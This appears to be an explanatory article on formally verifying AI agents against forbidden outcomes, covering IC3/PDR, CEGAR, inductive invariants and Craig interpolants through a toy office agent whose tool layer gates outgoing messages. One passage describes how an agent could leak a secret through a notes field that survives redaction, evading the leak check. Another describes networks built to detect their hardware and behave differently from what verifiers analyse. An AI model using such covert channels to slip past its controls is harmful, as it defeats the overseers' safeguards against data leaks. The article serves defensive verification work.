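# Property-directed verification of AI agents: can proving that specific forbidden outcomes never happen make assurance tractable?

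## What does it mean to check an agent against one forbidden outcome?

Property-directed verification checks a computer system against one named bad outcome. An engineer writes exact descriptions of the system and the outcome. An algorithm then searches for either a sequence of steps that leads to the outcome or a mathematical proof that no such sequence exists, examining only as much of the system's behaviour as it needs to settle the question. The approach comes from checking chips and programs. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) and IC3, later called property-directed reachability (PDR), are the two families of algorithms that made it practical.

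Researchers now want guarantees of this kind for AI agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a system in which a large language model (LLM) selects and sequences tool calls, sub-tasks or robotic actions. Some of those actions, such as an unauthorized payment, may be impossible to undo. The paper's review of 38 studies found no approach that was at once sound, complete, scalable, semantically grounded and compatible with a useful agent. It may be easier to prove only that one specific thing never happens, leaving most of the agent's behaviour undescribed.

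### An office agent as a transition system

Take an office assistant that runs on a language model. It can read a confidential file, strip the confidential material from its working context, and send messages outside the company. Between the model and the world sits a tool layer, ordinary software that receives the model's tool calls, applies rules to them and executes them. Three bits record what matters, and all three are 0 at the start:

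- s is 1 when a secret is in the agent's context;
- g is 1 when the outgoing gate is closed;
- b is 1 when a secret has left the company.

The agent has three actions.

| Action | When the tool layer allows it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| read_secret | always | sets s and g to 1 |
| redact | always | sets s and g to 0 |
| send | only if g = 0 | sets b to "b or s" |

The agent also has two variables that no rule in the table reads. One is a step counter that runs from 0 to 999 and then starts again. The other is a notes field that holds one of 1,000 values, which the model may overwrite each time it acts. Both start at 0. The three bits allow 8 combinations, so the whole system has 8 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 8 million states.

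This description is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, one or more starting states, and the steps that lead from one state to another. The forbidden outcome is the set of states in which b = 1, which make up half of the 8 million. A state is reachable if some sequence of steps leads to it from a starting state, and the system is safe if no forbidden state is reachable.

A person can check by hand whether the office agent can reach a forbidden state. At the start, (s, g, b) is (0, 0, 0). From there, send and redact change none of the bits, and read_secret leads to (1, 1, 0). In that state the tool layer blocks send, another read_secret changes nothing, and redact leads back to (0, 0, 0). Only two of the eight combinations occur, and b is 0 in both. Combined with every value of the counter and the notes field, these two give 2 million reachable states, none of which are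 forbidden.

Listing those 2 million states gives far more information than the check needs. The list also shows which notes can occur at which step count, but that doesn't affect whether a secret gets out. In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley, who originated the IC3 algorithm, calls methods "enumerative" if they build the strongest description they can of the reachable states. He points out that this description may be far stronger than a given property requires. A property-directed method uses the property to choose which facts about the system to establish.

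### The system and the policy

So far the model's own choices have played no part, because the table lists what the agent could do and not what it tends to do. A policy is the rule, here usually a trained neural network, by which an agent picks its next action from what it has observed. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, treat a policy π as a function from states to actions. They then define the policy-restricted system, which keeps only the steps that the policy takes. If T is the set of all steps (x, a, x′), from state x by action a to state x′, the restricted set is

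$$T^{\pi} = \{(x, a, x') \in T : \pi(x) = a\}.$$

Restricting the system to a policy only removes steps, which can never create a new path, so if the full system is safe, it is safe under every policy, however badly trained. Safety under one policy does not show that the full system is safe. Suppose a programmer deletes the condition g = 0 from send. In the full system, read_secret followed by send then leaks a secret. But a policy that picks redact whenever s = 1 never sends with a secret in context, so the system restricted to that policy remains safe.

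With the gate in place, the proof is about the tool layer, so it still holds if the model changes. Without the gate, the proof has to cover the network's choices in every state it can reach, and has to be redone if the network is retrained. For tool-using agents, *SoK* (2026), an overview of the attack surface of agentic AI, leans towards proofs about the tool layer. It suggests checking a simplified transition system, in which the model may produce any output, against properties such as "no external email without approval".

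### Safety and liveness

The requirement that a forbidden outcome never occurs is a safety property, in a technical sense of "safety" that is narrower than the everyday one. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, separated safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must eventually happen. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, give an example of each for an automated financial planner. The safety property is that the planner never invests before it has calculated the risk, and the liveness property is that every user request eventually gets a final response.

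The exact definitions came later. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if every execution σ that violates it has done so irremediably by some identifiable point:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ and β is any continuation. In the office agent that point is the send that sets b to 1, since no action ever sets b back to 0. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α still has some continuation that satisfies it:

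$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

No finite log can refute the claim that "every message the user requests eventually goes out," because an unsent message might still go out after the log ends.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They noted that proving the safety part requires a condition that always stays true, while proving the liveness part requires a well-foundedness argument, which roughly means showing that some quantity shrinks with each step and cannot shrink forever. Showing that a forbidden outcome never happens involves only safety. As the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. An office agent whose gate blocks every action would therefore pass a check for leaked secrets, even though it could not send any mail.

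The planner's rule about investing concerns the order of events, while a forbidden outcome is a set of states. An extra bit in the state description can record whether the risk calculation has taken place. The forbidden outcome is then the set of states in which the planner has invested and that bit is still 0. The office agent's b similarly records whether a secret has ever left.

### Invariants that hold and still prove nothing

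An invariant is a condition that is true in every reachable state. The walk through the office agent's states showed that "b is 0" is an invariant. Real systems have far too many states to visit, so property-directed methods are meant to avoid such a walk. The alternative is mathematical induction. If a condition holds at the start and no single step can break it, then it holds in every reachable state.

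An inductive invariant is a condition F that passes three checks. Write I for the starting states, T for the steps, P for the safe states, and a prime for the state after a step:

$$I \Rightarrow F, \qquad F \wedge T \Rightarrow F', \qquad F \Rightarrow P.$$

Every starting state satisfies F, every step from a state that satisfies F leads to a state that also satisfies F, and no forbidden state satisfies F. Bradley calls the first two checks by their traditional names, initiation and consecution. Neither requires tracing a path through the system. Consecution checks a single step from every state that satisfies F, including any the system can never reach.

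The condition "b is 0" holds at the start and excludes b = 1, but it fails that last clause, consecution. In the state s = 1, g = 0, b = 0, a secret is in context, the gate is open and nothing has leaked yet. This state satisfies "b is 0". Since g = 0, the tool layer allows send, which sets b to "0 or 1", that is, to 1. One step breaks the condition, so "b is 0" is not inductive.

The office agent can reach only (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), so it can never be in state (1, 0, 0). This means "b is 0" is true in every state the agent can reach, but induction cannot prove it because the condition alone does not rule out (1, 0, 0). A failed induction is therefore not evidence of a leak. Bradley calls a state like (1, 0, 0) a counterexample to induction.

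His own small example shows the usual fix. Two numbers x and y start at 1, and each step replaces x with x + 1 and y with y + x, using the old value of x. The value of y never drops below 1, but "y ≥ 1" is not inductive, because it allows the state x = −1, y = 1, from which a single step gives y = 0. The program never makes x negative, but "y ≥ 1" doesn't restrict x. Adding "x ≥ 0" repairs the proof, because every step preserves "x ≥ 0" and y cannot fall while it holds. Logicians call this strengthening, because the new condition admits fewer states than the old one. The new condition must also remain true after every step. The condition "x = 1 and y = 1" is stronger still, but the first step breaks it.

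Such a repair always exists for a safe system. *Incremental Property Directed Reachability* (Blankestijn and Laarman, 2023) states that P holds in every reachable state if and only if there is an inductive invariant that contains the starting states and lies within P. The set of all reachable states is the strongest such invariant, but writing it down means enumerating every reachable state. The useful invariants lie between that set and the bare property, and IC3 is an algorithm for finding one.

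### Asking a solver

Checking consecution state by state would be hopeless for a large system. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether some assignment of 0s and 1s makes a logical formula true, and it can treat all the states together. For the office agent the formula is

$$b = 0 \;\wedge\; T \;\wedge\; b' = 1,$$

with T written out as the rules of the three actions. If no assignment satisfied it, that one answer would establish consecution for all 4 million states in which b = 0. In fact the solver finds s = 1, g = 0, b = 0 with the action send, which is the counterexample to induction from above. No other combination of the three bits satisfies the formula.

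Counters, arrays and neural-network weights are awkward to encode as single bits. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers instead decide whether a formula can be true under the rules of a background theory, such as arithmetic. Barrett and Tinelli (2018), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, describe them as back-end engines for several kinds of model checking, the automatic checking of transition systems against properties. Vinzent and colleagues use them to check whether a neural policy would pick a given action in at least one state in a group.

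### Abstraction, and what the answer "safe" covers

Grouping states is the other main way to reduce the work of checking. An abstraction is a simplified system that allows every behaviour of the real one and possibly more. Vinzent and colleagues build theirs from predicates, which are true-or-false statements about a state, such as "x = 7" or "x ≤ y". States that agree on every predicate merge into one abstract state. The abstraction has a step from abstract state A to abstract state B whenever at least one real state in A has a step to a real state in B. Every real path therefore has an abstract counterpart, so if no abstract path reaches the forbidden outcome, no real path does either.

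The predicates "s = 1", "g = 1" and "b = 1" sort the office agent's 8 million states into 8 groups of a million each. This abstraction drops the counter and the notes field, and checking the 8 groups proves the original agent safe. With "b = 1" as the only predicate, there are two groups, which is too few to prove safety. The group with b = 0 includes the states in which s = 1 and g = 0, so the abstraction has a step directly into the forbidden group. No run of the real agent follows that path, so it is a spurious counterexample. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) introduced CEGAR, which uses spurious counterexamples to decide which detail to add to the abstraction.

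A verification method is sound if, whenever it returns "safe", the modelled system is safe. Testing is not sound. In an example from *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), a program is supposed to recognise prime numbers, and the only test is whether it returns "true" for 3. A program that only checks whether its input equals 3 passes. Longer test suites make it less likely that an incorrect program passes, but they don't rule it out.

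Completeness is the converse of soundness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a complete verifier as one that returns "true" for every property that is true. The two-group abstraction of the office agent is sound but not complete, because it can never certify an agent that is in fact safe. Wilf and colleagues note that, for programs in general, no analysis can be both sound and complete. That limit does not apply to finite systems, because a computer with enough time could visit every state, but the amount of computation required is an obstacle.

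Soundness applies to the modelled system, which may differ from the system in use. Even a small rounding difference can matter. In exact arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, but a computer working in single precision gets 0 because it cannot store the intermediate sum exactly. Szász and colleagues built neural networks that detect such features of the machine they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, because each analysed the network as if it ran in exact arithmetic. A proof about the office agent can also fail to match the system in use. It covers only the three actions in the table, so a secret could leave the company through a file-sharing tool missing from the description while b stayed at 0.

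## Why would a narrower question be cheaper to answer, and when is it not?

The argument for checking one forbidden outcome at a time is that a proof can be far smaller than the system it covers. The office agent has 8 million states, but a proof that no secret leaves the company needs only one short condition:

$$b = 0 \;\wedge\; (s = 0 \vee g = 1).$$

In words, the condition is that nothing has leaked and that the gate is closed whenever a secret is in context. It holds at the start, and read_secret and redact preserve it because each sets s and g to the same value. Sending requires g = 0, which implies s = 0 by the second half of the condition, so b stays 0. The condition is therefore an inductive invariant.

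The invariant admits 3 million states, a million more than the agent can reach, because it allows a closed gate with no secret in context. The extra states are harmless because none of them leads to a leak. If the step counter ran to a billion instead of a thousand, the system would have a million times as many states, but the invariant would stay the same length.

IC3 writes its invariants in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of clauses that must all hold, each an "or" of conditions on single bits. The office agent's invariant has two clauses. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (Feldman, Immerman and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that algorithms of this kind succeed when the invariant is not too long. In the paper's example, an n-bit number starts at 0 and every step adds an even number to it. The forbidden outcome is the number whose bits are all 1,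 which is odd. A separate setting, fixed for the whole run, determines which of the n bits is the last digit.

An algorithm that excludes dangerous states one at a time has to exclude every odd number under every setting, which is about 10.5 million states when n = 20. But there is an invariant with only 20 clauses, one for each setting, each stating that the last digit is 0. A simplified version of PDR finds it in about n² solver queries, or 400 when n = 20. Each time it finds a dangerous state, it drops as many details of that state as it safely can and excludes every state that matches the remaining details.

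### Cone of influence

An engineer can often discard much of a system before any search begins. The cone of influence of a property is the set of variables that can affect it. The engineer computes it by starting with the variables in the property, adding every variable used to update those, and repeating until no new ones appear. For the office agent, the property contains b. The rule for send uses s and g as well as b, and the other two actions set s and g to fixed values, so the cone is {b, s, g}. The counter and the notes field lie outside it, so the engineer can delete them, along with their million combinations, without changing the answer.

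*The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same analysis inside each solver query, so the solver assigns values only to variables relevant to that query.

The office agent's cone is small because the proof allows the model to take any action. If the proof covers a particular trained policy instead, the action depends on what the network observes. If the network reads its notes and the step count, both return to the cone, and the network's internal computation enters it too. Narrowing the question therefore reduces the work much more in a proof about the tool layer than in a proof about the model.

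Even a small cone can take a long time to check. *Efficient Verification of Multi-Property Designs (The Benefit of Wrong Assumptions)* (Goldberg, Güdemann and colleagues, 2017) tested a counter with a design error that sometimes stops it from resetting when it reaches its limit. The forbidden outcome is a value above the limit, and the shortest run that reaches it has to count all the way up. Bounded model checking, which searches for a failing run of at most a fixed length, took 0.3 seconds for an 8-bit counter and 723 seconds for a 12-bit one, and could not finish a 14-bit one within an hour. PDR solved the 18-bit counter in 1,278 seconds but failed on the 20-bit one.

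### The worst case stays hard

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory that their hardest cases require. For a finite system described by n bits and a compact list of rules, deciding whether it can reach a forbidden state is PSPACE-complete. This means the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in n, however long it takes. The problem is this hard because the bits can represent another computer's memory, plus one bit that becomes 1 if that computer outputs "yes". Deciding whether that bit ever becomes 1 is then equivalent to finding the result of any computation that fits in that memory. The forbidden outcome in these hard cases already concerns a single bit, so narrowing the question further cannot eliminate them.

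No general method can check programs with unbounded memory for even a forbidden outcome as simple as "the program reaches its last line", because such a method would solve Turing's halting problem, which is undecidable.

Neural networks are hard to check even for a single decision. Many are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In 2017 Katz and colleagues showed that checking one property of one such network is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange later repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem remains hard even with a single hidden layer. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function and the check is easy, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns. The NP-completeness result covers one output for one range of inputs, without any sequence of actions.

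Knowing that a short invariant exists does not make it easy to find. Feldman and colleagues proved that deciding whether a system has an invariant of polynomial length is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class one level above NP. The extra level arises because the question asks whether there is a short formula that every possible step preserves.

They also studied algorithms that learn about a system only by asking a solver "if α holds before a step, must β hold after it?" IC3 and PDR work this way. For some systems, every such algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even with unlimited computing power between them. Proofs that an inference algorithm is efficient are rare. *Invariant Inference With Provable Complexity From the Monotone Theory* (Feldman and Shoham, 2022) gives an algorithm that is efficient when the invariant is short both in CNF and in DNF (an "or" of "and"s), under certain conditions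 on which states are reachable.

### One forbidden state, half a million clauses

The narrowest possible forbidden outcome is a single state, and even that can require an enormous proof. Suppose a system has n bits that all start at 0, and each step flips any two of them. If the only forbidden state is the one in which the first bit is 1 and the rest are 0, the system is safe because every step keeps the number of 1s even.

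The only inductive invariant that proves it is "an even number of these n bits are 1". The invariant must include every state with an even number of 1s, because the system can reach them all. It must exclude every state with an odd number of 1s, because some series of flips leads from each of them to the forbidden state.

Suppose a clause in the CNF form of this invariant leaves out one of the bits. If the clause excludes a state, it also excludes the state with that bit flipped. One of the two has an even number of 1s, so the clause wrongly excludes an even state. Every useful clause must therefore mention all n bits, and such a clause excludes exactly one state. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ odd states, so the invariant needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses, which is 4 for three bits and 524,288 for 20 bits.

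The idea is simple, but the proof is long because of the language in which the algorithm has to write it. Suppose the proof may define helper bits. The first records whether bits 1 and 2 differ, the second records whether the first helper differs from bit 3, and so on. For 20 bits, this takes 77 clauses, with four for each of the 19 helpers and one stating that the last helper is 0.

Luka and Vizel (2025), in *Property Directed Reachability with Extended Resolution*, found a similar explosion in the number of clauses in a hardware benchmark. A buffer hands out k cells, a counter records how many are in use, and one bit per cell marks it as busy. The forbidden outcome is simply a counter value outside the range 0 to k, but the invariant needs on the order of 2ᵏ clauses. With k = 16, PDR took almost an hour and produced more than 65,000 clauses. Luka and Vizel's version, which adds helper bits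 when it detects certain patterns among the clauses, took 10 minutes and produced about 5,000. A tool layer that counts open approvals and keeps a flag for each would have the same structure.

There is no general rule for choosing which helpers to add. Su and colleagues tried a related remedy, allowing invariants to include a circuit's internal signals as well as its stored bits. This solved some cases that their default settings missed, but solved fewer cases overall than the defaults did.

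### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

All these methods rely on SAT solvers, and in October 2026 the theory of SAT changed. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment satisfies a CNF formula with three conditions per clause. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on n variables. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with AI-discovered algorithms and machine-checked proofs. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, and which also counts the satisfying assignments. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives OpenAI's running time, apart from a polynomial factor, as

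$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

This is subexponential but still far from polynomial. P versus NP remains open, as Fortnow noted on 3 December in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The completeness results above still hold because they compare problems with one another and don't depend on ETH. Faster algorithms for 3-SAT also don't carry over to every problem in NP. Fortnow points out that the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem are no faster than before, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

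Lower bounds that assumed ETH are no longer supported, although they may still be true. Some researchers now base such bounds on weaker assumptions. Siam (2026), in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT*, argues that substantially improving one SAT-related algorithm would give a 3-SAT method faster than even the new ones.

Practical solvers have gained nothing from the refutation so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that its algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Working solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which guesses values until it hits a contradiction, then records a new clause to avoid repeating it. Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that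 the new algorithm will never beat CDCL.

AI has improved practical solvers in a different way, by changing their code. The 2026 SAT Competition added a track in which an AI-tuned solver had to beat the best solver built without AI to win. A team led by Huawei won one of the track's categories, according to 机器之心's *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026), a Chinese news report published a month before the refutation.

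Faster solvers would help IC3 less than one might expect, because Su and colleagues report that its individual queries typically take milliseconds. Its running time depends mainly on how many queries it makes and how many clauses it has to learn. Feldman and colleagues' exponential lower bound is on the number of queries, so it would hold even if each query took no time.

### The cost of a list

People who deploy an agent usually want to rule out more than one outcome. Goldberg and colleagues note that hardware engineers sometimes write hundreds or thousands of properties for one design. Combining them into a single property can work badly, because its cone of influence (the part of the design that can affect it) is the union of all the separate cones. On one design, a combined check of 100 properties settled none of them in 10 hours. Checking them separately, while assuming in each proof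 that the others held, left 3 unsettled after 53 minutes.

Those assumptions are sound if every proof succeeds, even though they look circular. If any property failed, there would be a first moment of failure. All the properties would have held until then, so the proof for the one that failed first would have ruled that failure out.

Proofs can also share lemmas. Suppose the office agent's list has a second forbidden outcome, a secret in context while the gate is open. The condition "s = 0 or g = 1" rules this out and is inductive by itself. The proof about leaks was missing this same condition, and adding it immediately gives "b is 0".

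This kind of reuse works because an inductive invariant holds in every reachable state, whichever property it was found for. On a design with 630 properties, Goldberg and colleagues' tool left 505 unsolved after 10 hours when it started each proof from scratch. When it reused clauses from earlier proofs, it solved all 630 in 1.9 hours. Checking properties together was sometimes faster, though. On another design, the combined check settled 500 properties in 12 minutes, while separate checks took 54 minutes and left one unsolved.

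### Requirements that compare runs

Some requirements do not fit on such a list, however long it grows. The office agent's notes field survives redact, so a model could read a secret, write a note that depends on it, redact, and then copy the note into an outgoing message. The bit b would stay 0 throughout. A note with 1,000 possible values can carry almost 10 bits of the secret.

To rule this out, outgoing messages must not depend on the secret. No single run can violate this requirement, because the same message might have gone out whatever the secret was. A violation consists of two runs that differ only in the secret but produce different messages. This requirement therefore doesn't meet Alpern and Schneider's definition of a property, under which each run passes or fails on its own. Clarkson and Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties.

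A standard technique runs two copies of the system with different secrets and forbids any state in which their messages differ. This turns the requirement back into a reachability question, but it squares the number of states, from 8 million to 64 trillion for the office agent. The proof must also include the model again, specifically how its choices depend on what it has read, because if each copy may choose any action, their messages can differ for reasons unrelated to the secret.

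A stricter rule about single runs takes less computation to check. The tool layer can set an extra bit whenever the model writes a note with a secret in context, and block send until that note is erased. Ordinary reachability analysis can check this rule, but the rule also blocks messages based on harmless notes.

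## How does CEGAR find the detail that matters?

The proof that the office agent leaks nothing uses three bits and leaves out the step counter and the notes field. An engineer who knew this in advance could write the eight-state model by hand. In 2000, Clarke and colleagues wrote that abstraction was typically done by hand like this and often took considerable creativity. Their algorithm, CEGAR, automates abstraction by starting with too little detail for a proof and using each false alarm to decide what to add.

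### The loop

In the journal version of 2003, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, give the method in full. It comes down to four steps:

1. Group the states by a set of predicates, and work out which groups can step to which.
2. Search for a path from a starting group to a forbidden one. If there is none, report "safe" and stop.
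3. Replay the path on the real system. If a real run follows it to the end, report that run as a fault and stop.
4. If no real run follows it, the path is spurious. Add predicates that remove it, and return to step 1.

A single real step is enough to create an abstract one. For groups A and B,

$$A \to B \iff \exists x \in A,\ \exists y \in B,\ \exists a:\ (x, a, y) \in T.$$

Every real run therefore has a counterpart in the abstraction, so the answer "safe" is sound. This holds for any grouping, however crude, that keeps forbidden and permitted states in separate groups, and including the property's own predicate guarantees that separation.

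However, an abstract path may combine steps that no single run can take in sequence, so step 3 has to check each path before the algorithm reports a fault.

### Two refinements of the office agent

The loop can start from the office agent's two-group abstraction, whose only predicate is "b = 1". In this abstraction, a single send leads into the forbidden group. The algorithm replays this path from the real starting state, where (s, g, b) is (0, 0, 0). The gate is open, so send goes ahead, but no secret is in context, so b stays 0. The path is spurious, and the algorithm adds the predicate "s = 1".

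There are now four groups. Sending from the group with s = 0 and b = 0 leaves b at 0, so the one-step path is gone. A two-step path remains, where read_secret leads to the group with s = 1 and b = 0, and send leads from there to b = 1. In the replay, read_secret also closes the gate, so the tool layer blocks the send. This path is spurious too, so the algorithm adds "g = 1".

With all three predicates, there are eight groups. From (0, 0, 0) the search reaches only (1, 1, 0), so the algorithm reports "safe". These two groups are described by the condition "b = 0 and s = g", which is an inductive invariant. Neither false alarm depended on the counter or the notes field, so the algorithm never added a predicate about them.

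*IC3 Modulo Theories via Implicit Predicate Abstraction* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2013) describes an abstract path as a series of real steps with gaps between them. At each gap, the system may jump to any state that agrees with the current one on every predicate. In the second false alarm, a real read_secret leads to (1, 1, 0). With only b and s as predicates, the system may jump to (1, 0, 0), where a real send leaks the secret. Adding g rules out that jump.

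### Finding where a path fails

The office agent has one starting state, so replaying a path is little more than running the agent. If a system has many starting states, the replay must track a set of states. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with twelve states in four groups, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}, and an abstract path that visits the groups in order. The replay starts with states 1, 2 and 3, then reaches 4, 5 and 6. In the third group it can reach only state 9, which has no step into the fourth group, so the path fails there.

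State 9 is a dead end. The abstraction contained the path because state 7 has a step into the fourth group, but no real run reaches state 7. Any refinement that puts states 7 and 9 in different groups removes this false alarm.

State 8 is irrelevant because the replay does not reach it and it has no step onward, so it can be grouped with either of the other two states. In systems with many variables, this freedom makes the best split hard to find. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest split, which adds the fewest groups, is NP-hard. Without irrelevant states, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Their tool therefore treats irrelevant states like state 7, even though this may split groups more finely than necessary.

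Refining a model with spurious counterexamples is older than CEGAR. Kurshan's localization reduction, published in 1994, refined one variable at a time, either modelling it exactly or letting it take any value at every step. Clarke and colleagues' method can also divide a variable's values into groups. If one of the tool layer's rules depended on whether the notes field was empty, their method could use two groups, empty and non-empty, where Kurshan's would need all 1,000 values.

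The paper's largest test was a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 one-bit registers. Two other model checkers failed on it. CEGAR abstracted 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables and, after three refinements, found a previously unknown bug. Fujitsu's engineers had already reduced the design by hand from about 61,500 lines of code to 10,600, so the process was not fully automatic.

### Weakest preconditions

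Knowing where a path fails does not settle which predicate to add. One method works backwards from the condition that failed. The weakest precondition of a condition through a step is the least demanding requirement on the state before the step that guarantees the condition afterwards. For an assignment, the algorithm finds it by substituting the new value for the variable. Since send sets b to "b or s",

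$$\mathrm{wp}(b = 1,\; b := b \vee s) \;=\; (b \vee s = 1).$$

The formula on the right mentions s, which is how "s = 1" entered the office agent's abstraction.

Vinzent and colleagues adapted CEGAR to neural policies. Their procedure follows the path to the first condition that no real run can meet. This condition may be the rule permitting an action or the forbidden outcome itself. The procedure then carries the condition back to the start of the path by substitution and adds every formula produced along the way as a predicate. In the office agent's second false alarm, the first condition to fail is the rule that send requires g = 0, which supplies the predicate about g.

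Substitution is more complicated when programs use pointers. If two names may refer to the same place in memory, assigning to one may or may not change the other, so the formula has to cover both possibilities. *Lazy Abstraction* (Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, 2002) notes that a condition mentioning k memory addresses can produce 2ᵏ cases. A separate analysis of which pointers can refer to the same place rules out some of these cases.

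### Craig interpolants

Another method looks for a fact that explains why the two halves of a path are incompatible. The algorithm cuts the spurious path at some point. Formula A describes the starting states and the steps before the cut, and formula B describes the steps after it and the forbidden outcome. No real run follows the path, so A and B cannot both be true. A Craig interpolant, as Rümmer and Subotić (2013), in *Guiding Craig Interpolation with Domain-specific Abstractions*, define it, is a formula I such that

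$$A \Rightarrow I, \qquad B \Rightarrow \neg I,$$

and I mentions only symbols that A and B share. Here, the shared symbols are the variables that describe the state at the cut.

Suppose the algorithm cuts the office agent's second path just after read_secret. A implies that s and g are both 1 at that moment, while B requires g = 0 for send to go ahead. The formula "g = 1" follows from A and contradicts B, so it is an interpolant. It omits s, even though A also determines s, because the contradiction does not depend on s.

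Many solvers can extract an interpolant from their proof that A and B conflict. Each interpolant belongs to a particular point on the path, which helps the algorithm decide where in the program to track it. Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2004), in *Abstractions from proofs*, added this technique to their model checker Blast and used it on C programs of more than 130,000 lines. They report that approaches whose abstractions kept more unneeded detail could not handle these programs.

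### What each predicate costs

Every new predicate can double the number of groups. Thirty predicates allow more than a billion groups, and the algorithm must work out the steps between them. Cimatti and colleagues report that tools that compute the abstraction explicitly tend to break down at a few dozen predicates.

Computing the steps less exactly can save work. The version of Blast that Henzinger and colleagues described in 2002 considers each predicate separately and checks whether a step is certain to make it true or certain to make it false. The work then grows in proportion to the number of predicates instead of exponentially, but the method loses some connections between predicates. If a step sets two bits to the same unknown value, the method records nothing about either bit and loses the fact that they are equal. The abstraction still allows every real behaviour, so a "safe" result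 is still sound, but there may be more false alarms. Jhala and McMillan (2007) observed that such a weak approximation was enough to verify device drivers but failed on very simple programs when the property concerned data stored in arrays.

Cimatti and colleagues write the real steps and the permitted jumps into a single formula for an SMT solver, so they never have to compute the abstract steps. In their experiments, this approach solved problems with several hundred predicates, and as many as 800 in one case. A conventional CEGAR loop that found predicates by the same interpolation procedure, but built the abstraction explicitly, ran out of time or memory on most of the problems and solved only 10. This suggests that building the abstraction, rather than finding predicates, was the main obstacle.

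### Lazy abstraction

The basic loop uses the same predicates everywhere and rebuilds the whole abstraction after each false alarm. Lazy abstraction, which Henzinger and colleagues introduced in 2002, keeps one search tree and refines only the part where the false alarm arose.

Their example is a C function that must never take a lock it already holds or release one it does not hold. Inside a loop, the function takes the lock and copies the variable `new` into `old`. It then either releases the lock and adds 1 to `new`, or does neither. The loop repeats while `new` and `old` differ. When it ends, the function releases the lock.

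At first, the search tracks only whether the function holds the lock. It finds a path on which the function releases the lock inside the loop, leaves the loop, and releases the lock again. No real run can do this, because new is then one more than old, so the loop has to repeat. The algorithm works backwards using weakest preconditions and reaches the impossible requirement new + 1 = new at the top of the loop. It adds the predicate "new = old" from that point in the tree onwards and searches that part again.

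The proof for a separate branch of the function needs a predicate about a different variable. The search tracks that predicate only in that branch and does not repeat its work on the lock loop. It also stops following a path when the states it has reached at a program location have all been explored there already, so it does not have to follow a loop forever.

On a simplified Windows serial driver of 370 lines, Blast needed 28 predicates in total but no more than 18 at any one point. Eighteen predicates allow about 262,000 combinations, compared with about 268 million for all 28.

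Reusing old parts of the tree can keep the algorithm from finishing. Henzinger and colleagues give a small program for which a single predicate, "x = 0", is enough. If the algorithm keeps the old subtree below the point of refinement, it can find the same false alarm and make the same refinement forever. Deleting that subtree and searching again with the new predicate lets it finish.

### When the loop stops

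On a finite system, the basic loop always ends, because each refinement splits at least one group and every group contains at least one state. The office agent has 8 million states, so a loop that starts with two groups can make at most 7,999,998 splits before each state is in its own group. At that point the abstraction is the same as the real system, and no spurious path can remain. The loop needed only two refinements for this agent, but the termination argument doesn't guarantee such a small number.

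With unbounded data, the CEGAR loop can run forever even on a trivial program. Suppose an integer x starts at 0, each step adds 1, and the forbidden outcome is x = −1. The first abstraction has only the predicate "x = −1", so it groups 0 with all other numbers, including −2. This produces a false alarm in which the program reaches −1 in one step. A real run would need to start at x = −2 to do that, but x starts at 0, so "x = 0" is a correct interpolant.

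Adding it removes that path but leaves a longer one, from 0 to the group of remaining numbers and then to −1. The real value after one step is 1, so the next interpolant may be "x = 1", followed by "x = 2", "x = 3" and so on. Each predicate removes one false alarm but leaves another that is one step longer. Weakest preconditions have the same problem, because they produce "x = −2", "x = −3" and so on.

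The predicate "x ≥ 0" would end the search at once, since it holds at the start, every step preserves it, and it excludes −1. It is also a correct interpolant for the very first false alarm. Whether the loop finishes or runs forever therefore depends on which of two valid answers the solver happens to return. (The proof holds for mathematical integers. A 32-bit counter that wraps around would reach −1 after about 4.3 billion steps.)

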